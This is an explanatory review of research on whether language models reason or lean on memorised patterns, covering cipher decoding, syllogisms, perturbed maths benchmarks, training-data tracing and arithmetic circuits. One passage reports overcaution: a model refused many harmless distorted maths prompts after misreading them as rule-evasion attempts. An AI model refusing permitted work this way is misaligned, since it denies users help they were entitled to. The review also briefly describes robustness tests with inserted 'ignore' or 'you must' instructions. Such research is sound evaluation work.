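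In most of these tests GPT-4 answered immediately. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, had extra training to write a reasoning trace before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answers were most likely and 47% when they were least likely. Both scores are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is slightly wider. In all four tasks that varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

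With o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For example, it was 99.9% accurate at joining the second letters of words, compared with 3% for GPT-4. Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also did worse on ciphers with a shift of 12 than on those with the more common shift of 13, but only when the answers were less likely.

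The researchers suggest two explanations. A reasoning trace is itself generated text, so the same bias towards likely text could affect each step. Alternatively, o1 might generate several lines of reasoning and tend to select one that leads to a plausible-looking answer. OpenAI did not show users o1's traces, so the researchers could not check either explanation directly.

### Correct letters, wrong word

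Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, could look at the intermediate steps because they prompted GPT-4 to decode one letter per line before giving the whole word. They used seven-letter strings in five bands of likelihood, from words like "mariner" to nonsense like "xcbrouw", with every shift from 1 to 25. This let them separate three influences:

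- If probability matters, common words should be easier than nonsense.
- If the model relies on memorised material, accuracy should jump at a shift of 13, the most common cipher online.
- If each counting step can go wrong, accuracy should fall with the number of steps. Shifting back 25 places is the same as shifting forward one, so a shift of 13 should be the hardest.

All three patterns appeared. Accuracy fell towards the middle shifts, except for a jump at 13, and recovered at the high ones. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that written-out reasoning mixes memorisation with genuine but error-prone computation, and that it favours likely answers.

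Their counts for two of the shifts show where that preference matters most. Each row below covers 100 strings, and the last two columns count the strings where the final answer differed from the decoded letters and only one of the two was correct.

| Shift and type of answer | All letters right | Final answer right | Wrong letters, right answer | Right letters, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
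| 4, common words | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 13, common words | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

GPT-4 decoded the individual letters about equally well for common words and nonsense. Most of the difference in its final answers arose when it put the letters together. For example, it might correctly decode S, T, A, Z and then write "STAY". With nonsense at a shift of four, it decoded every letter correctly in 21 cases but gave the wrong final answer in 14 of them.

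The preference helped much more often than it hurt when the answer was a common word. This is a sensible way to correct errors if most messages are ordinary English, but it also means that a correct answer can follow faulty reasoning. At a shift of four, 34 of the 53 correct common words followed a trace with at least one wrong letter. GPT-4 may have made some of the corrections at a shift of 13 by remembering the decoded word directly instead.

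Poor arithmetic can't explain most of the errors. When Prabhakar and colleagues had GPT-4 perform the same shifts on numbers instead of letters, it was almost perfect.

### Newer models

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested models on decoding Caesar ciphers of real English words and of invented words. With a shift of three, GPT-4o decoded all 25 English texts but only 28% of the nonsense ones. They suspect that it had memorised the coded forms of common words. But with a shift of six, a much rarer cipher, it also scored higher on English (80%) than on nonsense (40%). A general preference for English would explain both gaps, though the experiment can't rule out memorisation.

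They also tested two models trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded the one nonsense message they gave it, but only after its reasoning repeatedly flagged the answer as possibly wrong because it did not make sense in English. QwQ-32B also flagged its decoded nonsense as possibly wrong, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. The preference for likely text appears in the models' reasoning, and it can make that reasoning longer than necessary even when the final answer is right.

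More recent evidence is less direct. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a way to strengthen the language ability of small models that read text in images. On 50 images of meaningless text, the model with stronger language ability made 11 mistakes, while a weaker

 one made 4. Some of the mistakes turned non-words into real words, such as "PEAEC" into "peace". The Bayesian account predicts this if the prior gets stronger while the visual information stays about the same.

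A model can also fail at a task with a fixed answer for reasons other than the answer's low probability. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often made mistakes when copying long strings exactly. In one experiment, the researchers repeated a short block until the string had 1,000 symbols, then flipped some symbols at random. The models did worse when fewer symbols were flipped, even though such strings are more predictable. Wen and colleagues attribute this to how models track position. A model may find its place by looking for a similar passage earlier in the text, and a repetitive string has many similar passages.

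No one seems to have published a repeat of the cipher comparison on the leading models of 2026, so the size of the effect in them is unknown. The effect may have largely disappeared for short messages, because these models are much more accurate and can often write and run a program to decode them. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues suggested running code as a possible remedy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) supports the general idea with tasks that require following fixed rules over many steps, including permutations, arithmetic and circuits. Models scored 77–95% when they used a tool for the computation and 17–45% when they reasoned in writing.

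### Believable conclusions and valid arguments

Logic problems usually ask for a short verdict such as "valid" or "invalid", so the correct answer isn't an unlikely string in itself. However, the arguments vary in how believable they are. Psychologists have long known that people reason better when a problem's content supports the logical answer, and they call this a content effect. For example, people often accept that if every student reads and some readers write essays, then some students write essays. This doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

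In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and several language models the same new problems. Content had little effect on accuracy in easy inferences, such as working out what follows if puddles are bigger than seas. With syllogisms, both were more accurate when the believability of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Their most common mistake was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable.

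The third task was a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule you must turn over D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Models also tended to do better with realistic rules. But some models did better with nonsense words than with arbitrary rules about ordinary things, which is hard to explain if unfamiliar text always makes reasoning worse.

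Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, measured the effect of a question's likelihood separately from the effect of its logical form. They filled 24 forms with 1,000 sets of everyday actions, such as Jane watching a show or John reading a book, and asked ten models whether each conclusion followed. The score was the correct answer's share of the total probability given to "Yes" and "No".

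Among the valid forms, models did slightly better on questions with lower perplexity (correlation −0.09). The form of the argument mattered much more. Llama-3-70B averaged 0.77 on modus ponens (if A then B; A; therefore B) and 0.52 on modus tollens (if A then B; not B; therefore not A). Averages also differed between questions with "may" (0.84) and "must" (0.55). Even o1, which Wang and Shi tested on a smaller sample by its written answers, did worse on modus tollens. It got 78% of those questions right, compared with all of the modus ponens questions.

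The correlation is weak partly because the questions came from similar templates and had similar perplexities. To widen the range, Wang and Shi replaced the everyday actions with nonsense, which raised perplexity from about 10 to about 30. The differences between logical forms stayed broadly the same. Logical form may not be completely separate from familiarity, since modus ponens is probably also more common in writing. But people find modus ponens easier too, so its frequency in the training data may not be the explanation.

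### Can strong models follow the form?

The syllogism study by Poddar and colleagues gives good evidence that some models can judge validity correctly even when it conflicts with believability. It used 40 syllogisms in four versions, including some with invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". The 14 models judged validity correctly 81.7% of the time on average, ranging from 51.9% for the smallest Llama model to 99.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Six models scored above 95%. When believability and validity conflicted, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still 99.2% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.6%. DeepSeek V3.1 was a little more affected, scoring 91.8% when they conflicted and 99.7% when they agreed.

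The average belief bias, 10.8 percentage points, is harder to interpret. Most of the invalid arguments in the set have conclusions labelled unbelievable, partly because the label includes nonsense. The published totals imply that a model that called every argument invalid would score 78% when the validity and believability labels agree and 26% when they conflict. Its measured bias would be 52 points even though its answers didn't depend on content. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest measured bias, at 46.9 points, but it recognised only 16% of the valid arguments, so much of that bias may reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect". This problem barely affects the strongest models, which were accurate on both groups.

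The strongest models' answers matched the believability labels only about 52% of the time, which Poddar and colleagues also describe as poor judgement of plausibility. But answering every validity question correctly would match those labels in 82 of 160 cases, or 51%, so the low score suggests that the models were judging validity, as the prompt asked.

*A Syllogistic Probe* (Zang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a subtler effect of content, whether models judge a syllogism differently when the things it mentions do not exist. In traditional logic, "all unicorns are hairy" implies that unicorns exist, while in modern logic it does not. Of the 24 forms of syllogism valid in traditional logic, only 15 are valid in modern logic. GPT-5 followed the modern rules on all 9,600 problems, in English and Chinese, whether or not the things existed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was less consistent, agreeing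 with modern logic on 99% of the English problems in one of these conditions and 64% in the other. On a benchmark that assumes traditional logic, GPT-5 would be marked wrong on the nine disputed forms, even though its verdicts depended only on the form.

Smaller models still have trouble separating form from content. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on this problem, found a large content effect in Qwen 3 4B. The model was more useful when it translated the syllogisms into logical formulas for a theorem prover to check. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduced the effect by rewriting each argument as an abstract structure, so the conclusion was no longer believable or unbelievable.

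## Does accuracy fall when a familiar problem is altered?

A model might solve a well-known problem only because the problem, or many like it, appeared in its training data. If so, it should do worse when a detail changes. Researchers test this by altering problems from public benchmarks and comparing a model's accuracy on the two versions. They rarely record likelihoods, but a model that keeps giving the original answer to an altered problem must be assigning that answer a high probability.

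### What a recited answer looks like

Researchers often show a model eight worked examples before testing it on school arithmetic. In one, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, so she has $8 left. Each invented version below changes one thing.

| Change | Altered problem | Correct answer | Answer that would suggest familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Omar has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. | $8 | None, because the old answer is still right |
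| Numbers | Olivia has $41 and buys six bagels at $4 each. | $17 | $8, the old answer |
| Irrelevant clause | Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, two of them with sesame seeds. | $8 | $14, from subtracting the two bagels because problems usually need every number |
| Deciding condition | Olivia has $23 and buys a bag of five bagels at $3 for the whole bag. | $20 | $8, from the old method |
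| Inversion | Olivia buys five bagels at $3 each and has $8 left. How much did she start with? | $23 | $8, the old answer |

Changing the numbers in a problem reveals whether a model has stored the answer, but not whether it has learned the template. If the problem is to find how much money is left after a purchase, subtracting quantity times price from the starting money still works, so a model can pass the test by relying entirely on the template. Detecting this requires a change that makes the usual method wrong, such as making $3 the price of the whole bag instead of the price of each item.

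Accuracy can also fall because the new problem is harder. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) tries to prevent this by requiring each altered logic puzzle to look much like the original, use the same principle, be about as difficult, and have a different answer.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind uses GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school maths problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates. For each template, they specified which names and numbers could change, the range for each number, and conditions, such as divisibility, that keep the answer a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each template, giving 50 test sets of 100 problems, and tested 25 models.

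For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. In a separate test, adding one clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data and cannot perform genuine logical reasoning.

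They also found that accuracy fell as problems gained clauses, but this is weak evidence that models rely on memorised templates, because any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on longer problems. If each step is right 95% of the time, a four-step solution is right 81% of the time and an eight-step solution 66%.

A wide gap between the best and worst test sets is also to be expected with 50 sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst were more than 12 points apart, although only names and numbers differed. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution usually lie about four and a half standard deviations apart, which here would be 13 or 14 points. The spread shows that the model solved some versions of a template and failed others, but that can happen without memorisation.

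### How much of the drop is chance?

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main comparison on 20 of the 25 models, all of them open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. For each one, they fitted the equation

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·v + u

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one, and u adjusts for the difficulty of each template. A model that can't handle a template will probably fail most versions of it, so the adjustment is needed to avoid counting 50 versions as 50 independent pieces of evidence. If b is negative, altering the problem lowers the odds of a correct answer.

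Długosz and colleagues measured the uncertainty in b by drawing 100 templates at random with replacement, refitting the equation, and repeating this 2,000 times. The p-value is twice the proportion of refits in which b falls on the less common side of zero. For example, Gemma 2 9B's p-value of 0.024 means that altering the problems did not lower the odds in about 1.2% of refits.

Eight of the 20 models had a p-value below 0.05. But with 20 tests at that threshold, about one model would fall below it by chance even if the alterations had no effect on any of them. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on until one is above its threshold. Only the result for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. The next smallest p-value, 0.013 for Phi-3.5-mini,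 was above its threshold of about 0.0026, so the procedure stopped there.

The other 19 models may also have had a real drop, because a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a difference of several points. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. So many falls would be extremely unlikely by chance if the models' results were independent, but all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those problems were slightly easier than the altered ones, most models would do worse on the altered ones for that reason alone.

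### Harder arithmetic

The original problems seem to have easier numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers in a similar range, but Długosz and colleagues found a clear shift towards larger ones. The proportion of numbers below a given size differs by up to 12 percentage points between the two sets. Larger numbers are rarer in training data, and models may have to split them into more tokens.

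To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues summed the logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in each problem and included the total in their equation. Eight models had shown a significant effect before the correction for multiple tests, and in four of them the effect was no longer significant once the total was included.

They also asked the models to write a short Python program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared. It scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the altered problems with one program format, and 66.0% and 63.8% with another. When it wrote its solutions in words under headings, its score still fell from 63.0% to 46.0%. The only drop that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests therefore seems to come mostly from arithmetic errors.

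Two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, had drops of 7 to 8 points that disappeared when Długosz and colleagues reworded the worked examples. The researchers could find no explanation for these drops except the repetition of learned patterns. However, neither drop was significant after the correction, so chance could also explain them.

Arithmetic errors are a less likely explanation for the drop in newer models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 altered problems from GSM-Symbolic and their originals. Reasoning in words, the model scored 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the altered versions. It got 18 problems right only in their original form and 5 only in their altered form. Writing code didn't shrink the gap, which was 1.7 percentage points with a single program and 1.4 with step-by-step programs. The 1,000 pairs came from only 100 templates,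 so a few templates could account for much of the difference.

Another way to control for arithmetic difficulty is to choose the new numbers more carefully. *Beyond Compression* (2026) describes tests based on 100 competition problems, with paraphrases, translations and digit-preserving changes to the numbers. The number changes alter the correct answer but should leave the arithmetic about as hard. The paper also specifies many attempts at each problem, which reduces noise.

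### Rewording and small samples

A paraphrase keeps the numbers and the answer, so harder arithmetic can't explain a drop in accuracy. But testing with paraphrases can't reveal when a model matches the reworded problem to the original and reproduces the memorised correct answer.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared the scores of 47 models on four benchmarks with their scores on paraphrased and synthetic questions. Of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only three had gaps distinguishable from noise on both the paraphrased and the synthetic questions. The smallest detectable gap was between 3.4 and 5.0 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, so a drop like Haiku's would have been too small to detect.

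Scores on small competitions are even noisier. *Magenta* (2026) tests models on paraphrased problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for K2-Horizon-375B and from 80.0% to 70.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. With 30 problems, those drops amount to one problem and three problems.

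*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a competition on telling robust reasoning from shortcuts, reports larger falls on individual problems. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one geometry problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on another fell from 60% to 30% with typing errors added.

These are selected examples, not averages. The round percentages suggest about ten attempts at each version. If so, a fall from six correct answers to three could easily be chance, and even a fall from ten to six would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The organisers also made "expert" changes, which use mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions to mislead a model without changing the answer. One reduced GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on a problem from 70% to 20%. Such a change can show that a model relies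 on a familiar convention, but it can also make the problem harder to interpret.

Ambiguity can affect original problems too. In one GSM8K problem that Kutakh discusses, Allan has 40 cannoli and twice as much corn. He buys 60 more cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". That could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he buys, for a final total of 200, or 40 fewer than the 100 he now has, for a total of 240. Haiku nearly always solved the original with all three methods. On the altered versions, it failed 9 times out of 11 with either coding method and twice when reasoning in words. Kutakh concludes that code makes it easier to set up a problem wrongly. Another possibility is that the model had learned the intended reading of the familiar version, which would have hidden the ambiguity.

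Mild changes to wording now have little effect on stronger models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses 4,473 altered tests made from the same 100 problems as GSM-Symbolic, with five levels of severity. The scores below are accuracy, weighted towards the tests whose text changed most.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
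|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Spelling and typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas GSM-Symbolic reported drops of up to 65%. The two studies inserted different sentences, so their results are not directly comparable. The largest drop for the two strongest models came from instructions such as "ignore" or "you must" that pointed to a wrong method. That tests which instructions a model follows, and a model could fail it without relying on templates.

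### Distorted text

Some tests make a problem hard to read without changing the mathematics. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 distortions to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. These included reversing the letters in every word, mixing two problems together letter by letter, and writing the text back and forth across a grid. Most prompts explained how to undo the distortion.

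GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Some open models' accuracy fell much further, by an average of 47% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude 4.6 Opus's fell by 52%, but mainly because it refused to answer many of the distorted prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified them as attempts to get around its rules.

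Tokenisation probably explains much of the large drops in open models. A model usually reads a common word as one or two tokens, but reversing or scattering its letters breaks it into many unfamiliar pieces. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored zero on some of the distortions that separate letters. Gemini also had trouble when the text ran up and down a grid, scoring 65% on the 2024 problems, compared with 99% when the text ran back and forth horizontally. The problems and answers were the same, so the difference must come from reading the text.

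Decoding may also hurt the reasoning that follows. When Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt, all five open models did worse on the last problem than when it was the only one. A long attempt at decoding might interfere with later reasoning in the same way.

Golikov and colleagues interpret the open models' results as a sign of overfitting to standard text. That may be right, but their test can't show whether a model depends on a familiar solution. Once the model has decoded the text, it has the original problem and can recite the answer if it knows it, so a high score doesn't rule out memorisation. A low score may only mean that the model couldn't decode the text.

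### When the usual method is wrong

The changes most relevant to template reliance keep a problem's familiar form but make its usual solution fail. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems, one with a simple change as a control and one with a hard change, after which the original method might no longer apply. Every model did worse on the hard versions. These may also need more difficult mathematics, so the drop alone is not clear evidence of template reliance. The errors are better evidence, because many came from applying a known technique without checking whether it still suited the problem. Showing the model the original problem and its solution could make this worse.

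The Monty Hall problem is a clear example. In the usual version, a car is behind one of three doors. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door that has no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, changed the prize in the Monty Hall problem from the car to one particular sheep, which is behind one of the three doors. The other two hide an ordinary sheep and the car. The host, who can't tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door with a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary one. You had a 1/3 chance of first choosing the special sheep, in which case the host was certain to show the ordinary one. You had the same chance of first choosing the car, in which case the host would show the ordinary one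 only half the time. Staying is therefore twice as likely to win as switching.

Several models still said to switch, which is exactly the mistake that reciting the famous solution would produce. A model could also choose "switch" by miscalculating, since this is one problem with three possible answers.

Avena and colleagues also disguised classic probability puzzles without changing their structure, and accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. Some stronger models recognised the originals anyway, so the drop may understate how much familiarity helps. But the disguised puzzles may simply be harder to understand.

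Problems with no answer test a related weakness. When Golsefid removed information that a problem needed, the four models identified the problem as unanswerable in 92–95% of cases. When a problem had an impossible premise, the three larger models did so in only 7–8% of cases and mostly carried out the arithmetic in the rest. The smallest model, Phi-4-mini, identified 47% of these problems as unanswerable.

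One possible reason is that missing information leaves a slot in the template empty, while an impossible premise can leave every slot filled. The instruction to give a number might have discouraged objections, but it applied to both kinds of problem. Golsefid used GPT-4o-mini to score the responses and did not check a sample of the scores against human judgements. Missing information can be harder to notice in advanced mathematics. On one olympiad problem from Štefánik and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 100% on the original to 10% on a version with no solution.

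### Asking the question backwards

Inversion keeps most of a problem's content but asks for a different number. In *REVERSEMATH*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid one number in each original problem, supplied the original answer, and asked for the hidden number. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the problems to sound natural and checked that each had a unique answer. The researchers then tested 20 models on six benchmarks.

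Accuracy did not consistently fall. DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 56.8% to 37.5%, but Gemma3-27B's accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 16.4% to 43.6%. Some inverted problems may be easier because the hidden number is small enough to guess and check. Changes in average accuracy are therefore poor evidence for or against memorisation here.

Models from the same family tended to fail on the same inverted problems, which suggests that the failures depend on shared training as well as difficulty. In some cases, a model gave the original problem's answer to the inverted question. One model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, then decided that a number of feet could not be negative. It next wrote that 100 − |−1| = 20, although the result is 99 and 20 was the answer to the original problem.

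Memorisation could explain this, but the inverted problem also states the original answer, so the model might have copied 20 from the prompt. A cruder version of the test, which left the original question in the prompt beside the new one, supports that possibility. The rate of original answers on GSM8K problems rose from 1.4% to 5.7%.

Models gave the original answer to altered problems more often on older benchmarks, which is some evidence of memorisation. The rate was 2.9% on MATH-500, whose problems date from 2021, compared with 0.4% on AIME 2025 and 0.2% on AgentCoMa, which dates from 2026. Older problems have had more time to enter training data, but these benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty. These rates are all small, so reciting the old answer can explain only a minority of the mistakes on most of the benchmarks.

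None of these comparisons includes the leading models of late 2026. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that newer models may cope well with distorted text, but they don't show how often those models apply a familiar method where it no longer works.

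## Can reliance on memorised patterns be traced to training data and model internals?

A model that gives the original answer to an altered problem may well have memorised the original, but the answer alone doesn't show which training text was responsible or what happened inside the model. To find out, some researchers search the training data. Others train models on data whose contents they control, or change a model's internal activity and see which abilities it loses.

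### Matching wrong tokens to the training data

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced STIM, a method that scores every token in a reasoning trace. At each position, it ranks the model's 20 most probable next tokens twice, once by the model's probability and once by how often they accompany some earlier text in the training data. The score is the correlation between the two rankings, so a score near 1 means that the model's ranking closely matches the ranking by frequency.

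STIM does this for three kinds of earlier text, and the one with the highest score counts as the dominant source:

- The local source is the run of words immediately before the token.
- The mid-range source is the set of tokens in the model's own earlier output that influenced it most.
- The long-range source is the set of tokens in the prompt that influenced it most.

In one example, a model had to count how often "pitanga", a fruit, appeared in a list. It went through the list item by item, then wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the mid-range source and 0.03 for the prompt. "Appearing 5" is a common phrase, and the model seems to have completed it instead of counting. In another example, the model had to convert the binary number 10010110 to decimal and wrote 180 instead of 150. In that case, the strongest association was with numbers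 in the prompt.

Li and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose training data are public, on school maths problems, bare formulas, counting and capitalising book titles. A second model found the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in that step. The local source was dominant for 44% to 67% of the wrong tokens, depending on the task, with the highest share on ordinary GSM8K problems. Within a faulty step, the token with the highest score was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random.

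The 67% is hard to interpret without the same figure for correct tokens, since the preceding words could easily be the strongest influence on those too. The method also favours the local source. It looks for the longest run of preceding words that appears in the training data followed by the token the model wrote. Long runs are rare, so that token may be the only one of the 20 candidates that ever follows the run. Because it is also the model's top choice, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.38, a boost the other two scores don't get.

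Comparing right and wrong steps avoids some of these difficulties. Correct steps had higher scores than wrong ones on ordinary problems, but lower scores on versions with larger numbers, decimals, binary or other unusual features. Familiar patterns therefore seem to help on typical problems and hurt on unusual ones, much as GPT-4's bias towards real words helped it decode ordinary messages but made it worse at decoding nonsense. But STIM only measures correlations, so it can't show that a frequent phrase caused a particular mistake.

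### Training on known data

Researchers can get closer to a cause by controlling what a model trains on. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn to associate a sentence pattern with a subject area. They took facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works and gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries used sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France." They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on about 21,600 examples, then asked for the same facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern from another subject.

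| Model size | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The models did much worse when a fact they had learned appeared in the wrong pattern. They did almost as well as usual when antonyms changed the meaning but kept the pattern. But the pattern wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers filled it with random words of the right parts of speech, accuracy fell to between 0.13 and 0.24.

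These results show that a model can learn to use a sentence pattern as a cue, but the experiment's design more or less forced it to. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the sentences neutral, so their wording doesn't show whether they are about a country, an employer or a genre. In training, the pattern was often the best clue to which fact the sentence called for. A model that has learned this might reasonably respond to the genre pattern with a genre, which would be scored as wrong. The wording of ordinary questions usually makes clear what kind of answer is needed, so the pattern is less useful.

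Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, controlled the training data more completely by inventing a small language of formulas. Each formula combines the variable x with up to six operations, such as addition, division, sine and square root. They listed about 7 million distinct formulas and trained small models from scratch on a million of them. Each model receives 1,000 input-output pairs and must write a formula that produces them.

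Because the researchers had the full list, they could measure how far any test formula was from the training set, both by the formula's structure and by the shape of its graph. For each measure, they trained models on formulas from the central 80% and tested them on unseen formulas from both the centre and the outer 20%.

Graphs with an unfamiliar shape did not change accuracy. The models solved 13.1% of problems on the first attempt both in the centre and outside it. An unfamiliar structure lowered accuracy from 18.8% in the centre to 13.0% outside it. This is a drop of 5.8 percentage points, which the paper describes in relative terms as over 30%. Larger models did better in both regions, but the gap did not close.

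Part of the gap may come from difficulty, since some of the structurally unfamiliar formulas are longer than any in training. Voigt and colleagues interpret their results as a kind of fuzzy retrieval, partly because the unfamiliar problems the models solved tended to be closer to training examples than the ones they failed to solve. But the models kept about 70% of their accuracy on structures outside the training region, and they could not have copied those formulas from the training set. The experiment is good evidence that models produce familiar forms more easily, but weak evidence that they can produce nothing else. The models were also small and wrote no reasoning before answering.

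### How models do arithmetic

The most detailed evidence from model internals is about simple sums. A model could store the answers, carry out a general procedure like the column addition children learn, or do something in between.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic. They ran the model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different arithmetic prompt, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. Replacing the activity of most components made little difference. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

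Many of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the probability of all the numbers in that range. Others responded to a number's last digits or to its remainder after division. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to such a rule, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Rules this loose can still pick out an exact answer. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, another boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. The first two allow 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 satisfies the third. If the third neuron responds too weakly, 168 and 178 will score almost as high as 158. On this account, a model should give some wrong answers much higher probability than others, unlike the invented model of addition in which all wrong sums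 were equally likely.

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. The same mechanism was present in Pythia's saved training checkpoints, starting with the earliest one at which the model was good at arithmetic. The researchers conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor a store of memorised answers. One limitation is that they chose the list of rules themselves. Another is that these models read a number like 226 as one token, and a model that reads digits separately might work differently.

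In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models add using something closer to a general algorithm. They found that models represent numbers along a helix, a shape that winds round as it moves forward. The model combines the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, then produces the answer from it. They call this the Clock algorithm because it resembles adding hours. On a clock with ten positions, moving 6 places from 0 and then 8 more ends at 4, the last digit of 14.

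The two accounts partly overlap, since a neuron that responds to remainders could be detecting a position on such a clock. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these periodic features but think they are only part of the mechanism. The features' importance also varies by model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found that the most clock-like directions in Llama 3.1 8B's activity accounted for 84% of the effect of changing its internal representation of the answer. In the newer Gemma 4 12B, they accounted for only 23%.

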